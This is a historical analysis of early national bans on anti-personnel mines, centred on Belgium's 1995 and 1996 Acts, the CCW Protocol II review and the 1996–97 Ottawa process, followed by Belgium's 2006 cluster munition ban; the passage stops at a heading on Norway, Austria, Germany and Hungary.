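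An export moratorium also left a country's own army free to use mines. France announced in autumn 1995 that it would stop producing and exporting mines and begin destroying its stockpile, but it reserved the right to use them. South Korea could stop exporting mines without removing any of the mines that defended it against the North. Goose counted 18 states in favour of an immediate and comprehensive ban, so at least 13 of the 31 with export moratoria did not yet support one.

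### A first step, or protection for newer mines

In a debate reported by the United Nations (1995), the US representative called the export moratorium a first step towards eliminating mines. Mexico's delegate had made a similar point in 1993, despite his criticism. Events in Britain and the EU partly support this view. Britain went from a partial moratorium to a complete one in 21 months, and the EU did so in under 17. A government that had stopped exporting mines also had one less commercial reason to resist a treaty.

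Critics saw the limited moratoria as a way for richer armies, which could afford self-destructing mines, to keep the weapons they wanted. Hansard records that in June 1995 Britain and the United States agreed on proposals for a "control programme" to regulate the production, stockpiling and transfer of mines, which they took to a meeting in Budapest. At Vienna that autumn, the United States mainly proposed that all mines scattered by aircraft or artillery should self-destruct, and should also deactivate if that mechanism failed. Goose, who was campaigning for a total ban, thought the delegates were mainly concerned with protecting their own stocks. Australia's delegate, whose government was not yet calling for an immediate ban, also told the Assembly that some positions taken at the conference had less to do with military need than with the cost of bringing stockpiles up to new standards.

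Pakistan's complaint about a monopoly does not fit the limited moratoria very well, however. A country that stops all exports but keeps its own mines denies others a weapon it still uses, whereas Britain was willing to sell its newer mines to any member of the CCW. But the Humanitarian Practice Network pointed out that poorer states that could not afford self-destructing mines might start making cheap ones.

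The critics have the stronger case for 1993 to 1995. Britain had declared self-destructing mines legitimate before it announced any moratorium, and neither version of its policy up to March 1995 ruled out selling them. The complete moratoria of 1996 do not show that ministers had planned them all along, because they came when the review conference was ending or already over, and the Council expressly cited the conference's outcome. But a partial moratorium did not commit a government to defending the mines it had exempted, and Britain and its EU partners dropped the exemption within two years.

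## Belgium's 1995 law and other early national bans

On 9 March 1995, six days before Britain widened its partial export moratorium, Belgium adopted an Act covering the production, trade and use of anti-personnel mines. Landmine Monitor's *Belgium Mine Ban Policy*, a profile from the campaigners' own monitoring project, calls Belgium the first country to ban these mines comprehensively by law. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation* makes the same claim. The claim is probably right, but the Act left the Belgian army much more freedom than "comprehensive" implies, and parliament had to amend it 15 months later.

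### Mines in the arms law of 1933

Nine senators introduced the bill on 10 March 1994. Its two lead sponsors, Lallemand and Dardenne (1994), argued in *Voorstel van wet betreffende anti-personenmijnen, valstrikmijnen en soortgelijke mechanismen* that the CCW's rules on mines would be hard to apply because nobody could effectively monitor the countries that laid them or force those countries to comply. They hoped a Belgian ban would inspire the CCW's members at their 1995 meeting to revise the convention.

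The senators amended a law of 3 January 1933 on making, trading and carrying weapons. Article 3 of that law lists prohibited weapons, Article 4 bans making, repairing, selling, distributing, importing or transporting them, and Article 20 sets the penalties. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsontwerp betreffende anti-personenmijnen, valstrikmijnen en soortgelijke mechanismen* (1995) gives the text that the Senate passed on 19 January 1995, which puts anti-personnel mines and booby traps first in the Article 3 list, before daggers, sword-canes and folding guns.

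That addition also banned import, export and transit through Belgium, because an Act of 1991 and a royal decree of 1993 automatically applied those bans to any weapon prohibited by the 1933 law. According to Lallemand and Dardenne, the bans extended to parts and to the technology for making the weapons.

Article 22 of the 1933 law exempted weapons ordered for the State, so the mine ban needed a separate clause to cover the army. That clause barred the State for five years from using, acquiring or supplying mines, except to train specialists in mine clearance. Belgian soldiers were clearing mines in Cambodia at the time, and the army wanted to go on buying new models to study. The ban on private manufacturers and dealers was permanent.

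Because the clause was part of the 1933 law, the criminal penalties in Article 20 also applied to public authorities. *Wetsontwerp betreffende anti-personenmijnen, valstrikmijnen en soortgelijke mechanismen* (Coveliers, 1995), the report of the Chamber's justice committee, records its rapporteur's concern that the responsible minister could be prosecuted if the State broke the ban, which had no precedent. The defence ministry's representative thought such a case very unlikely because arms purchases went through strict legal checks. The justice minister promised a note on the question, but it had not arrived when the committee closed its report.

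The Act defined a mine much as the CCW's protocol did, but it covered only devices designed or adapted to be set off by a person rather than a vehicle. Lallemand and Dardenne explained that this would include an antitank mine adjusted to a person's weight, and submunitions deliberately set to lie on the ground like mines. One member of the justice committee took it to cover antitank mines and submunitions in general, which the wording does not support. A later bill, printed by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, proposed extending the ban to cluster bombs, and Belgium dealt with those in a separate law in 2006.

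### The defence ministry's objections

The justice committee debated the bill on 15 February 1995. The defence ministry's representative, who was the minister's chief of staff, had three objections:

- **Soldiers' safety.** He called mines indisputably defensive weapons that served only to hold back an enemy. The Belgian army had to mark its minefields precisely so that it could recover the mines later, and he did not want members to judge it by the anarchic mine-laying in Cambodia.
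- **NATO solidarity.** President Clinton had not supported so radical a ban, and favoured self-destructing mines for the time being.
- **No effect where the problem was.** A Belgian law would do nothing for Cambodia or the other regions where people were laying mines.

One member answered the first point by saying that recent wars had turned the mine into a purely offensive weapon. This was overstated, since a minefield around a camp is defensive. Another argued more cautiously that the end of the Cold War had changed the military case. She added that fear of mines kept refugees from going home, which raised the cost of food aid, medical care and peacekeeping. A year later, in the Chamber's defence committee, a member gave a stronger reply, recalling that Belgian forces had last used these mines in Korea in 1951.

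Nobody in the justice committee replied to the NATO objection. The defence minister himself partly answered it in 1996, when he reported that the government had cited the Act in UN and NATO operations to oppose rules of engagement that would have let Belgian troops lay mines. Evidently, a small ally could refuse to lay mines without leaving the operation. In the same debate, one member asked what Belgian troops should do if their partners laid mines, a question this refusal did not settle.

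Members did not dispute that a Belgian law would not clear Cambodia's minefields, but they argued that it would influence other governments. Beaufays, a Christian Democrat, wanted Belgium to use its lead to press other countries at a meeting of the Inter-Parliamentary Union in late March and at the CCW review conference later in the year. Saussus, from the Green group, worried that Belgium might have to attend the conference as an observer, because it had to ratify the CCW six months beforehand to vote. The ministry's representative replied that Belgium had deposited its ratification in New York on 7 February.

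Because of this timetable, several members accepted the five-year limit, which they disliked, rather than delay the bill. Beaufays thought it was sometimes better to go step by step than to risk not moving at all, and Saussus's group refused to consider any amendments. The committee unanimously approved every article and then the whole bill.

### What the first Act left open

The ministry's representative correctly called the army's part of the ban a moratorium, since it would lapse after five years unless the cabinet renewed it by decree. The cabinet could renew it as often as it liked without asking parliament. The representative defended the five-year limit as a chance to review the international situation before deciding what to do next.

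In the Senate, the defence minister wanted the Act to let the army use mines in case of necessity. Senators replied that this exception was unnecessary because the army could use even prohibited weapons in circumstances of force majeure. The exception therefore stayed out of the text, but the ministry's representative told the Chamber committee that the senators' interpretation gave the troops a certain guarantee of safety.

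Coveliers asked for the exception's legal basis. He argued that if Belgium banned a weapon in an ordinary war because of the suffering it caused, it could not allow the weapon in a war fought out of necessity. The representative said only that the exception rested on a principle established by courts and legal scholars, and the committee did not pursue the question. A year later one member insisted that parliament had rejected the exception, while another said that it still allowed Belgium to meet NATO standards. Both were partly right, since the senators had refused to write the exception down on the ground that it already existed. The Mine Ban Treaty leaves much less room for this argument, because it prohibits use "under any circumstances".

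The third gap was that the bill did not require the army to destroy the mines in its depots. The representative opened the debate of 15 February by saying that the ministry would nevertheless destroy its remaining 140,000 mines in the coming months. Saussus had heard that the army held 340,000. The representative conceded that this was correct, and that the army would destroy just over 100,000 in a first phase lasting more than a year. Saussus objected that the minister had promised the Senate to destroy two-thirds of the stock but now seemed to be keeping two-thirds. He thought a few hundred mines would be enough for training deminers.

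The bill that the committee approved that day still did not mention stocks. Parliament had begun the debate with a figure for the army's holdings that was less than half the true number.

### The Act of 24 June 1996

By October 1995 it was clear that the army intended to keep 120,000 mines, supposedly for training. Cuyt (1996), in *Wetsvoorstel tot wijziging van de wet van 3 januari 1933*, reports that Van der Maelen, the sponsor of a new bill, told the Chamber's defence committee on 26 March 1996 that the first law's drafters had expected the stock, now put at 350,000, to disappear almost entirely. But they had barred the State only from using, acquiring and supplying mines, not from keeping those it had, so Van der Maelen's group had concluded that it could not accuse the army of breaking the law.

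A year after the 1995 Act passed, the defence minister also read its ban on use narrowly, arguing that the spirit of the Act did not exclude a marked and recoverable minefield protecting Belgian troops abroad. Van der Maelen thought the troops had already lost the right to use mines, abroad as well as at home, and was surprised when a member asked what would replace such protection. The text supports Van der Maelen, since it bans the State from using mines except for training.

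Some members had doubts about going further. Mairesse thought it dangerous for Belgium to remain an "eternal pioneer" if the rest of the world did not follow, and would have preferred to wait a few years and assess the response. Eeman called mines cowardly weapons but thought it naive to give up a weapon that others would probably use without hesitation. Some evidence supported their doubts. The minister acknowledged that most countries had not followed Belgium's example and that the CCW review had not produced the hoped-for results, although the conference still had a session to run.

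The committee then debated how quickly the army could get rid of its mines. The government had already decided to destroy two-thirds of the stock, which the minister attributed to new NATO standards, not the 1995 Act. It was negotiating a contract to destroy 213,000 Belgian mines and 180,000 Dutch ones by the end of 1997. An immediate ban on stockpiling would have put the government in breach of the law. The minister asked for a deadline for taking the necessary decisions, but Van der Maelen wanted a deadline for the result, and the committee gave the government three years. It rejected Eeman's softer wording, which would have had the government reduce the stock to a "strict minimum".

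The committee passed the bill by nine votes to none, with three abstentions. The text that the Chamber adopted on 2 May, the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsontwerp tot wijziging van de wet van 3 januari 1933* (1996), became the Act of 24 June 1996 and changed the law as follows:

| | Act of 1995 | After the Act of 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Private manufacture and trade | banned permanently | no change |
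| Use, acquisition and supply by the State | banned for five years, renewable | no change |
| Stockpiling and sale by the State | not mentioned | banned for five years, renewable |
| Existing State stocks | no duty to destroy them | destruction within three years |
| Training exception | mine-clearance specialists | specialists and soldiers taking part in clearance |

The time limit survived because Van der Maelen feared that removing it would break the consensus behind the bill. He had no personal objection to Van Hoorebeke's amendment to remove it, which the committee defeated by 11 votes to 1. In *Letter dated 17 October 1996 from the Permanent Representative of Belgium*, Reyn (1996) described the two Acts to the UN as a complete ban on use and left out the five-year limit. A text from the Belgian Chamber of Representatives in its 1999–2000 session still proposed deleting the limit. By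 then the treaty bound Belgium, so a lapse in the national ban would not have freed the army to lay mines.

The duty to destroy the stock had a more lasting effect, because a cabinet that let the ban expire would have had almost no mines left. Belgium's *Initial Article 7 Report* (1999), its first declaration under the treaty, lists the second Act with the date 19 July 1996, probably the day of publication, which would put the deadline in July 1999. The army finished in September 1997, nearly two years before that date. According to Landmine Monitor, it had destroyed about 433,441 mines, more than three times the ministry's first figure and some 80,000 more than the 1996 figure. The total may include mines destroyed before the debates, but the published figures do not explain the difference. Belgium still held 2,066 mines for training at the end of 2018.

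### What the ban cost Belgium

Landmine Monitor's *Executive Summary 1999* (1999) lists Belgium among the major past producers and exporters of mines, alongside Italy, France and Britain. One company, Poudres Réunies de Belgique, made six types of anti-personnel mine and nine types of antivehicle mine, and Belgian anti-personnel mines have turned up in at least eight countries, including Angola, Iraq and Somalia. Production stopped in 1990. In 1993 the company went bankrupt and Belgium banned transfers.

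The 1995 Act therefore did not close any factories. Belgium gave up a stock that the army was already reducing and a weapon that it had not used for 44 years. This helps to explain the unanimous committee vote of 1995, but it also makes the Belgian ban weak evidence of what a country with an active landmine industry or a threatened border would do. The defence ministry still thought the mines worth keeping and resisted the ban in both debates. Parliament overruled the ministry on a question of military equipment, which the US Congress did to its own military only briefly, through its moratorium on use.

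### Austria, France and South Africa

Austria, by contrast, destroyed its mines in the summer of 1995, before it had a ban law. Human Rights Watch's *Europe/Central Asia* quotes the Austrian foreign minister, Wolfgang Schüssel, as saying that the Austrian Red Cross collected 120,000 signatures for a ban law in 1996 and that a federal law prohibiting anti-personnel mines came into force at the beginning of 1997.

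Schüssel said that Austria was possibly the first comparable country to put a total ban into practice, which is compatible with the Belgian claim. In late 1995 Belgium had a law but still held at least 340,000 mines, while Austria had no mines, though it had no law either. Austria's position would have taken longer to reverse in a crisis than Belgium's, because the Austrian army would first have had to buy or make new mines. At least one Belgian statement, published by Human Rights Watch, acknowledges the difference by crediting the country's total ban to "the 1995 Law as amended in 1996".

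France stopped short of both, giving up the use of mines in 1996 except in cases of absolute necessity. It thus stated openly the exception that Belgian senators had left unwritten. A minister told the Assemblée nationale that the armed forces had begun to reduce their stock in September 1996, and that the government was drafting a law against production and export. He said the law would confirm existing practice, because France had neither produced nor exported mines for more than ten years. If so, France's earlier halts to exports and production had cost its industry nothing either. One deputy replied that arms manufacturers seemed to be getting round the rules.

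South Africa's legislation lagged years behind its policy. The country made its export ban permanent in late 1995, but its defence minister did not ask parliament to enact the Mine Ban Treaty into domestic law until the Republic of South Africa's *Anti-Personnel Mines Prohibition Bill* (2002). The bill also provided for the destruction of mines and for domestic and international inspections. The Belgian Acts had no inspection rules, and in 1995 it took a member of parliament with better information than the ministry offered to establish how many mines the Belgian army owned.

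## The Ottawa process, 1996 to 1997

The CCW's members revised Protocol II in three sessions between September 1995 and May 1996, as the senators behind Belgium's law had hoped, but they only tightened the rules for using mines. Nineteen months after the last session, 121 governments signed a total ban. They had negotiated it outside the CCW, under different rules, without Russia and China and over American objections.

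### What the CCW review changed

A group of government experts spent almost two years preparing a draft for the review conference, which opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995. Three weeks of talks there left Protocol II unchanged, according to the United Nations (1996), although the members did adopt a new protocol against blinding lasers. They met twice more in Geneva and adopted an amended Protocol II on 3 May 1996. The United Nations' *Further Restrictions on Anti-Personnel Land-Mines Adopted by Review Conference on Injurious Weapons* (1996) sets out the main changes:

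- Anti-personnel mines made after 1 January 1997 must contain at least eight grams of iron, or the equivalent, so that metal detectors can find them.
- At least 90 per cent of the mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery must self-destruct within 30 days. A back-up must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.
- Mines laid by hand must meet the same standards unless they lie in a marked area.
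- The rules apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states.
- Members may not transfer the mines that the protocol prohibits.

Under the new standards, up to 1,000 of every 10,000 scattered mines could still be live after a month, and up to ten after four months. A member that could not comply immediately could delay applying the standards to its older mines for up to nine years. Russia had wanted 15 years. Australia's delegate said a few states would not agree to anything without a long delay.

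The consensus rule blocked proposals from several countries. The United States wanted a procedure for investigating suspected violations and a requirement that antitank mines be detectable. It got neither, and members agreed only to consult each other and meet once a year. India proposed a ban on all mine transfers and another on all scattered mines, the type the American army relied on most. Ireland's delegate said her government had accepted the text as the "outside limit" of what consensus allowed.

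The amended protocol also defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily" designed to be set off by a person. According to the United Nations, a UN official warned during the last session that this wording would exclude hybrid mines, which had another main purpose but could also be set off by a person.

The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations defended the protocol in *Amended Mines Protocol* (1998) and recommended that the United States ratify it. The committee argued that if states had fully observed these rules for the past 30 years, uncleared mines would be causing little or no humanitarian problem. That may be true, but the new rules, like those of 1980, relied on armies and rebel groups to comply without inspections. The ICRC objected that the protocol banned no existing type of mine except undetectable ones and would encourage armies to buy a new generation of mines.

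Support for a total ban grew quickly during the conference. The UN Secretary-General counted 14 governments in favour when it opened and 34 when it closed. Sixteen of those 34 did not belong to the CCW, so they had no say in amending its protocol. Britain, France and Portugal also declared their support during the final session. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) puts the total by then at more than 40. (Maslen and Herby both worked for the ICRC and attended the later negotiations in its delegation.) On the last day, Canada's delegate, Mark Moher, called the protocol the best outcome available and announced that Canada would host a meeting for governments and organisations that wanted a comprehensive ban.

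### Axworthy's deadline

The meeting took place in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. Fifty governments attended as full participants, and another 24, including Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, came as observers. China was neither a participant nor an observer. Declaring support for a ban did not yet demand very much of a government. The United States was a full participant even though President Clinton had said in May that he would protect its right to use mines in Korea.

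The participants agreed to seek a binding ban treaty as early as possible. In his closing speech, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegations by inviting all governments to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign one. Only about 50 governments had publicly supported a ban, and many people thought the amended protocol was the strictest agreement possible at the time. If few states had returned to sign, the campaign would have suffered a public defeat.

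A statement to the Canadian parliament that November (openparliament.ca, 1996) justified the deadline as a way to keep up the momentum and focus it on building political will. The deadline also put pressure on governments that favoured a ban in principle but were in no hurry to negotiate one. The UN Secretary-General, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL, a coalition of campaigning organisations) and the president of the ICRC immediately backed it.

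In November the United States introduced a UN resolution urging states to "pursue vigorously" a binding agreement against the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. It had 84 sponsors, according to the United Nations (1996). The General Assembly adopted it on 10 December by 157 votes to none, with ten abstentions. The resolution did not specify where governments should negotiate, so both supporters of the Ottawa process and those who wanted to use an existing forum could cite it.

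### The route through the Conference on Disarmament

In January 1997 the Clinton administration chose to negotiate a landmine ban in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that negotiates arms control treaties and decides by consensus. According to a later summary by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, the administration argued that a ban would make a significant humanitarian difference only if the main producers and exporters joined. Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran would not negotiate anywhere that others could outvote them. The administration hoped to begin with an export ban, which these countries might accept, and then work towards a full ban.

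As predicted, Russia and China stayed out of the Ottawa process, but the members of the Conference could not agree to start talks. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, reported in 1997 that some developing countries regarded mines as "the poor man's weapons" and suspected rich countries of trying to take them away. Non-aligned members also argued that a ban was a humanitarian matter that did not belong in an arms control body. American officials gave the Conference until 27 June to take up the subject, after which they would look for another forum. On 18 August the United States announced that it would join the final Ottawa process negotiations, in Oslo.

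Supporters of the Ottawa process were partly responsible for the deadlock. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin 1997), a report from the Oslo negotiations, describes "much blocking and counter-blocking" in Geneva that spring and summer. Sources close to Canada told Velin that the Canadian government wanted the deadlock, at least until its own treaty was ready. The Conference's failure in 1997 is therefore weak evidence that it could never have negotiated a ban.

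The events of 1998 are better evidence. In October, ten months after the Mine Ban Treaty opened for signature, the Clinton administration was still trying to set up a committee in Geneva to begin negotiations. Velin had found that few people expected the Conference to produce more than a ban on transfers. The Conference has never concluded a treaty on mines, so a government that rejected the Ottawa process to wait for Russia and China would have had no treaty from the Conference to sign.

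Some supporters of a ban still worried about going ahead without the major powers. Australia suggested in June 1997 that the treaty might be a "permanent partial solution". The ICRC answered such concerns by pointing out that two major powers had voted against the ban on expanding bullets in 1899, and some states took decades to ratify the 1925 protocol against poison gas, yet most states had observed both. These precedents show that a treaty can survive limited support at first, but not that the states outside it will follow. A ban also left room to work with the states that refused it, since they could still join the amended Protocol II, and its annual meetings gave both groups a place to discuss mines together.

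### From the first draft to Brussels

Austria circulated a complete draft treaty within weeks of Axworthy's speech. It worked quickly because it took much of the material from the CCW negotiations and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1992. The draft proposed a total ban, so when governments met to discuss it, those that wanted something weaker had to argue for each change.

Representatives of 111 governments discussed the draft in Vienna from 12 to 14 February 1997. They were about evenly split over the word "primarily", which Austria had copied from the amended protocol. Opinion then moved against it, and Austria dropped it from the second draft in March.

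Germany hosted 121 governments in Bonn on 24 and 25 April to discuss verification. The German government wanted detailed checks like those in other disarmament treaties. Other governments saw the ban as humanitarian law, which traditionally set a clear rule and left enforcement largely to each state. Norway, Sweden and Switzerland later argued that strict checks might discourage states from joining. The ICRC favoured independent investigations but urged governments not to let verification delay the ban. The final treaty requires annual reports and allows fact-finding missions, which is more than the amended protocol offered but well short of routine inspection. A senior source told Velin that this was a "loose system" that set a bad precedent.

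The drafts changed considerably over ten months, as Maslen and Herby's account shows:

| | First Austrian draft | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | "primarily" designed to be set off by a person | designed to be set off by a person |
| Destroying stocks | one year, plus one more if needed | four years |
| Clearing mined land | five years, plus two more if needed | ten years, with renewable extensions |
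| Reservations | none | none |
| Ratifications needed | 40 | 40 |

Negotiators gave states much more time to clear mined land than Austria had first proposed, mainly because heavily mined countries could not have met a five-year deadline and would have had to stay out of the treaty or break it. But the negotiators did not let states keep more mines. The treaty left out a British proposal to exempt land of little economic value, made with the Falkland Islands in mind, and a Spanish proposal to allow production of mines for training.

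In Brussels, from 24 to 27 June, 97 of the 156 governments present signed a declaration. It called for a comprehensive ban, endorsed the goal of signing a treaty before the end of the year and sent Austria's third draft to the Oslo conference. Governments that signed the declaration could vote in Oslo, while the others could attend only as observers.

### Rules that protected the draft

The Oslo conference opened on 1 September 1997 under Jacob Selebi, South Africa's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament. If delegates could not reach consensus, they could decide by a two-thirds majority, a rule Norway had adapted from the negotiation of the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions. The Arms Control Association noted that any change to the Austrian draft also required this majority.

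The Christian Science Monitor's *World's Small Powers Bypass US and UN to Ban Land Mines* reported that 89 states took part. No single state had a veto, as each did in the CCW. If all 89 had voted, a state that wanted an exception would have needed 59 others to support its amendment, and 30 opponents could have stopped it. African states made up about a third of the participants, and many of them, including Angola and Mozambique, had severe mine problems. They stayed together, so nobody could weaken the draft without them.

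The delegates proposed at least 57 amendments but never voted on any. One participant told Velin that the chair could judge where the majority lay. The voting rule still mattered, because delegations could tell when they would lose a vote. The ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines* records that the conference adopted its rules by consensus, so the United States had little ground to complain about the procedure.

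The two-thirds rule also made the draft harder to strengthen. Switzerland wanted to require states to prosecute any of their nationals who used mines or ordered their use, but the conference did not accept this.

The treaty prohibits reservations, which are declarations that exempt a state from part of a treaty it joins. At Oslo several governments tried to delete this prohibition or suspend it in wartime. Without it, France could have ratified with its exception for "absolute necessity", and other states could have written exceptions for their own armies. One government proposed allowing temporary use of mines "under exceptional circumstances for its national security", but the others rejected this because they thought it would undermine the whole treaty. States could still declare how they interpreted the text. On ratifying, Canada stated that its soldiers would not break the treaty merely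 by taking part in a UN operation in which a state outside the treaty used mines.

The ICBL attended the conference as an official observer, and at least four delegations (Australia, Canada, Austria and the Netherlands) included someone from a non-governmental organisation. Some of these people negotiated for their governments on aid to mine victims. Australia had already put a campaigner on its delegation to the CCW talks in 1995, so campaigners' presence alone cannot explain the conference's stronger result. The ICBL got a reference to the social and economic reintegration of survivors into the text, but could not get a fixed limit on the mines that states may keep for training.

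The majority of the Senate committee held the campaigners' involvement against the treaty. It complained that they had criticised the United States throughout, and that nobody could seriously discuss security because few delegations included military officers. The second complaint deserves some weight, but the delegates discussed the defence of Korea at length, inside and outside the conference hall, and most did not accept the American conclusion.

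### The American conditions

The American delegation arrived with five demands, which the Senate committee sets out in detail:

- **Korea.** The treaty would not apply to states supporting a UN military command where that command had concluded an armistice. Only Korea fitted the description.
- **Mixed systems.** The ban would exclude anti-personnel mines packed together with antitank mines. The US Air Force's Gator bomb, for example, held 72 antitank and 22 anti-personnel mines.
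- **Delay.** The treaty would take effect only after 60 ratifications, including those of all five permanent members of the UN Security Council and 75 per cent of the historic producers and users of mines. When this failed, the United States asked that any state be free to postpone the main prohibitions for nine years.
- **Withdrawal.** A state could leave when its supreme interests were threatened, even in the middle of a war.
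- **Verification.** States would have to report in more detail, and fact-finding missions would have clearer procedures.

Only the last had some success, with German help. By 16 September the Americans had so little support that they asked for a 24-hour suspension. That night the Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton to discuss dropping everything except a long delay, an idea that the ICBL and the firmest supporters of the ban denounced. The United States gave up the permanent exception for Korea and asked for nine years there instead, along with the exemption for mixed systems. The next day the head of its delegation, Eric Newsom, said that he had found no support for this position (RFE/RL, 1997). The conference agreed on the text that day and formally adopted it on 18 September. Clinton announced that the United States would not sign, saying that he had to make American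 soldiers "as secure as possible" (Garamone, 1997, *U.S. Will Not Sign Land Mine Ban*).

Two of the demands would have seriously damaged the treaty. Russia and China have never joined, so a treaty that needed all five permanent members of the UN Security Council would still not be in force. The treaty took effect in March 1999, so any country that joined and chose the nine-year delay could have kept laying mines until March 2008.

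Even people who disliked the treaty found the exemption for mixed systems hard to defend. To keep the Gator legal, American negotiators proposed counting an anti-personnel mine near an antitank mine as an anti-handling device, which the treaty allowed. One negotiator compared this to painting "dog" on the side of a cow. Near the end of the negotiations, the Americans dropped their requirement that the exempted mines self-destruct. The Senate committee's majority pointed out that any country could then have packed hundreds of simple, long-lasting mines around a single antitank mine.

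The Korean exception would have weakened the treaty least, because it applied to one border, and the military case for mines was strongest there. American officials feared that without them the North could destroy Seoul, a city of ten million, before its attack was stopped. But James Hollingsworth, a retired general who had commanded a corps in Korea, thought that scattered mines would endanger refugees and slow American counter-attacks, and he called their value there minimal. The other governments worried mainly about the precedent, because several of them had borders or islands of their own to defend. The United States never offered to sign in return for the Korean exception alone, and its last proposal still included the exemption for mixed systems.

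Given what they knew in September 1997, the delegates in Oslo were right to refuse the exceptions the United States wanted. An American signature would have committed the largest military power to give up most of its anti-personnel mines eventually, and it would have made it easier for NATO allies to fight alongside American troops without breaking the treaty. But the exceptions would have immediately weakened the rule for every member, while American ratification remained doubtful. Clinton needed two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and most members of its foreign relations committee opposed any ban on self-destructing mines. The delegates also thought that no concession to the United States would bring in Russia or China.

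### The signing

On 3 and 4 December 1997, 121 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa, more than twice as many as had participated fully in the conference there 14 months earlier. Canada, Ireland and Mauritius also ratified it at the signing.

The treaty needed 40 ratifications to enter into force. This number was a compromise between governments that wanted more, because of the risk in giving up mines early, and the ICRC, which pointed out that the Geneva Conventions had needed only two. States that did not want to wait could declare that they would apply the main prohibitions immediately, and Mauritius and Switzerland had done so by the end of April 1998. In September 1997 The Christian Science Monitor reported that even optimists expected the ban to take at least two years to come into effect, but it took less than 18 months.

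## National cluster munition bans and the Oslo process

On 13 November 2003 in The Hague, a coalition of 170 organisations from 50 countries launched a separate campaign against cluster munitions, according to a written question in the Assemblée nationale. Belgium then passed the first national ban on the weapons before a treaty existed, as it had done with mines in 1995.

### Belgium's ban of 2006

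The Senate passed Philippe Mahoux's bill on 7 July 2005. Like the mine ban, it amended the weapons law of 1933. It defined a submunition as any munition that separates from a parent munition to function, and made no exception for small numbers, low failure rates or self-destruct mechanisms.

Van der Maelen (2006) reported on the debate for the Chamber's defence committee in *Projet de loi complétant la loi du 3 janvier 1933*. He had sponsored the second mine law ten years earlier, and he wanted Belgium to follow the same sequence, with a national ban first and an international treaty afterwards.

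This time a Belgian company stood to lose business from a ban. Forges de Zeebrugge (FZ), based in Herstal near Liège, had a German contract to develop a 70 mm rocket for the Tiger attack helicopter. Each rocket held eight submunitions, and each submunition had two fuses. One fired on impact, and the other fired independently 35 seconds after release so that nothing live would remain on the ground. The contract required 99 per cent reliability.

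Jean-Claude Lacroix, who spoke for the Belgian defence industry, offered to support the bill if parliament exempted munitions with fewer than ten submunitions. The exempted munitions would need guidance, and a self-destruct or neutralising mechanism that worked 99 per cent of the time. He took the number ten from the Norwegian government's ethical investment fund, which did not exclude companies that made munitions with fewer than ten submunitions. By his count, only five of the 150 types on a list compiled by Handicap International, a charity campaigning for the ban, had so few, so the exemption would leave nearly all of them banned.

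Van der Maelen replied that an army could fire ten rockets with ten submunitions each instead of one with a hundred. He also thought a 1 per cent dud rate was still high, since it would leave 20,000 duds from the 2 million submunitions he said had fallen on Iraq, and manufacturers measured the rate in ideal test conditions. Kevin Bryant of Handicap International, who had spent 24 years in the British army, added that guidance steers only the container, and the submunitions fall freely once it opens.

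The jobs argument was weaker than it sounded. Lacroix said FZ's work supported 250 people, directly and indirectly. Mampaey (2005), a researcher at the Brussels peace institute GRIP, used national bank data to show that FZ itself had about 46 full-time posts in 2004 and a turnover of €19.3 million. Lacroix estimated that the submunition contract involved 10,000 hours of work at FZ and at least 8,000 at its main suppliers. At roughly 1,600 hours a year, that is about 11 years of work for one person. The larger loss depended on his prediction that Germany would then buy all its helicopter rockets elsewhere, which would affect 150 jobs.

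The army had less at stake because, although it still owned artillery shells with submunitions, it was about to retire the weapon system in a reorganisation. Its representative objected mainly that the definition would cover smoke and illuminating shells, which also release smaller projectiles. Bryant answered that the definition covered only devices designed to explode, and the committee agreed.

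Ingrid Meeus, a Flemish Liberal, argued that a very strict law would probably remain purely Belgian, whereas a realistic one might persuade other countries. Van der Maelen disagreed, citing the mine negotiations, in which poorer countries had refused an exception for mines that only rich armies could afford. He thought Belgian diplomats could not ask for a total ban abroad while Belgium kept its own advanced models.

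On 1 February 2006 the committee voted 11 to 5 to reject an amendment close to the industry's proposal, and passed the bill by the same margin. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Projet de loi complétant la loi du 3 janvier 1933* (2006) records that the full Chamber adopted the Senate's text unchanged on 16 February. A campaigner complained in SIR's *Belgium* that the Italian Senate had never discussed an identical bill from late 2004.

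### The exception for anti-tank weapons

The majority began to back away from the ban almost immediately. Expatica's *Belgian news in brief, 17 February 2006* (2006) reported that the governing parties were ready to weaken it to protect jobs at FZ and, above all, to avoid a dispute with the United States. On 23 February, four deputies from those parties, including Van der Maelen, introduced a second bill.

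It exempted smoke and illuminating munitions, as the army wanted. It also exempted munitions that could be used only to pierce and destroy armoured vehicles, provided that the user could control their path and destination, that they could not saturate an area, and that they could explode only on impact. A co-sponsor told the defence committee of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives that this would reassure the Walloon manufacturer and the port of Antwerp, which feared a ban on transit.

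FZ's rocket probably did not meet these conditions, at least if a court read them literally. Its submunitions fell unguided, and the second fuse worked by timer, not on impact. Robert Denis, a French-speaking Liberal, thought the exception contradicted itself, because anything that can pierce a tank can also kill a soldier. Parliament nevertheless included the exception in the weapons act of 8 June 2006.

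The act gave Belgium three years to destroy its stock. According to The Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, the stock held 115,210 artillery shells with 10.1 million submunitions, not counting a few hundred shells kept for training. A contractor in Italy finished destroying them in August 2010, 14 months late. In March 2007 parliament also banned Belgian banks from owning shares in cluster munition manufacturers or lending to them. JURIST (2007) reported that two large banks, KBC and Fortis, had already ended such investments.

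Belgium gave up an ageing stock, as it had with mines, but it also banned a weapon that one of its companies was about to produce for an ally. The 2006 cluster munition ban is therefore better evidence than the 1995 mine ban that a parliament will accept a cost to industry, though that cost fell on a single small firm.

### Norway, Austria, Germany and Hungary

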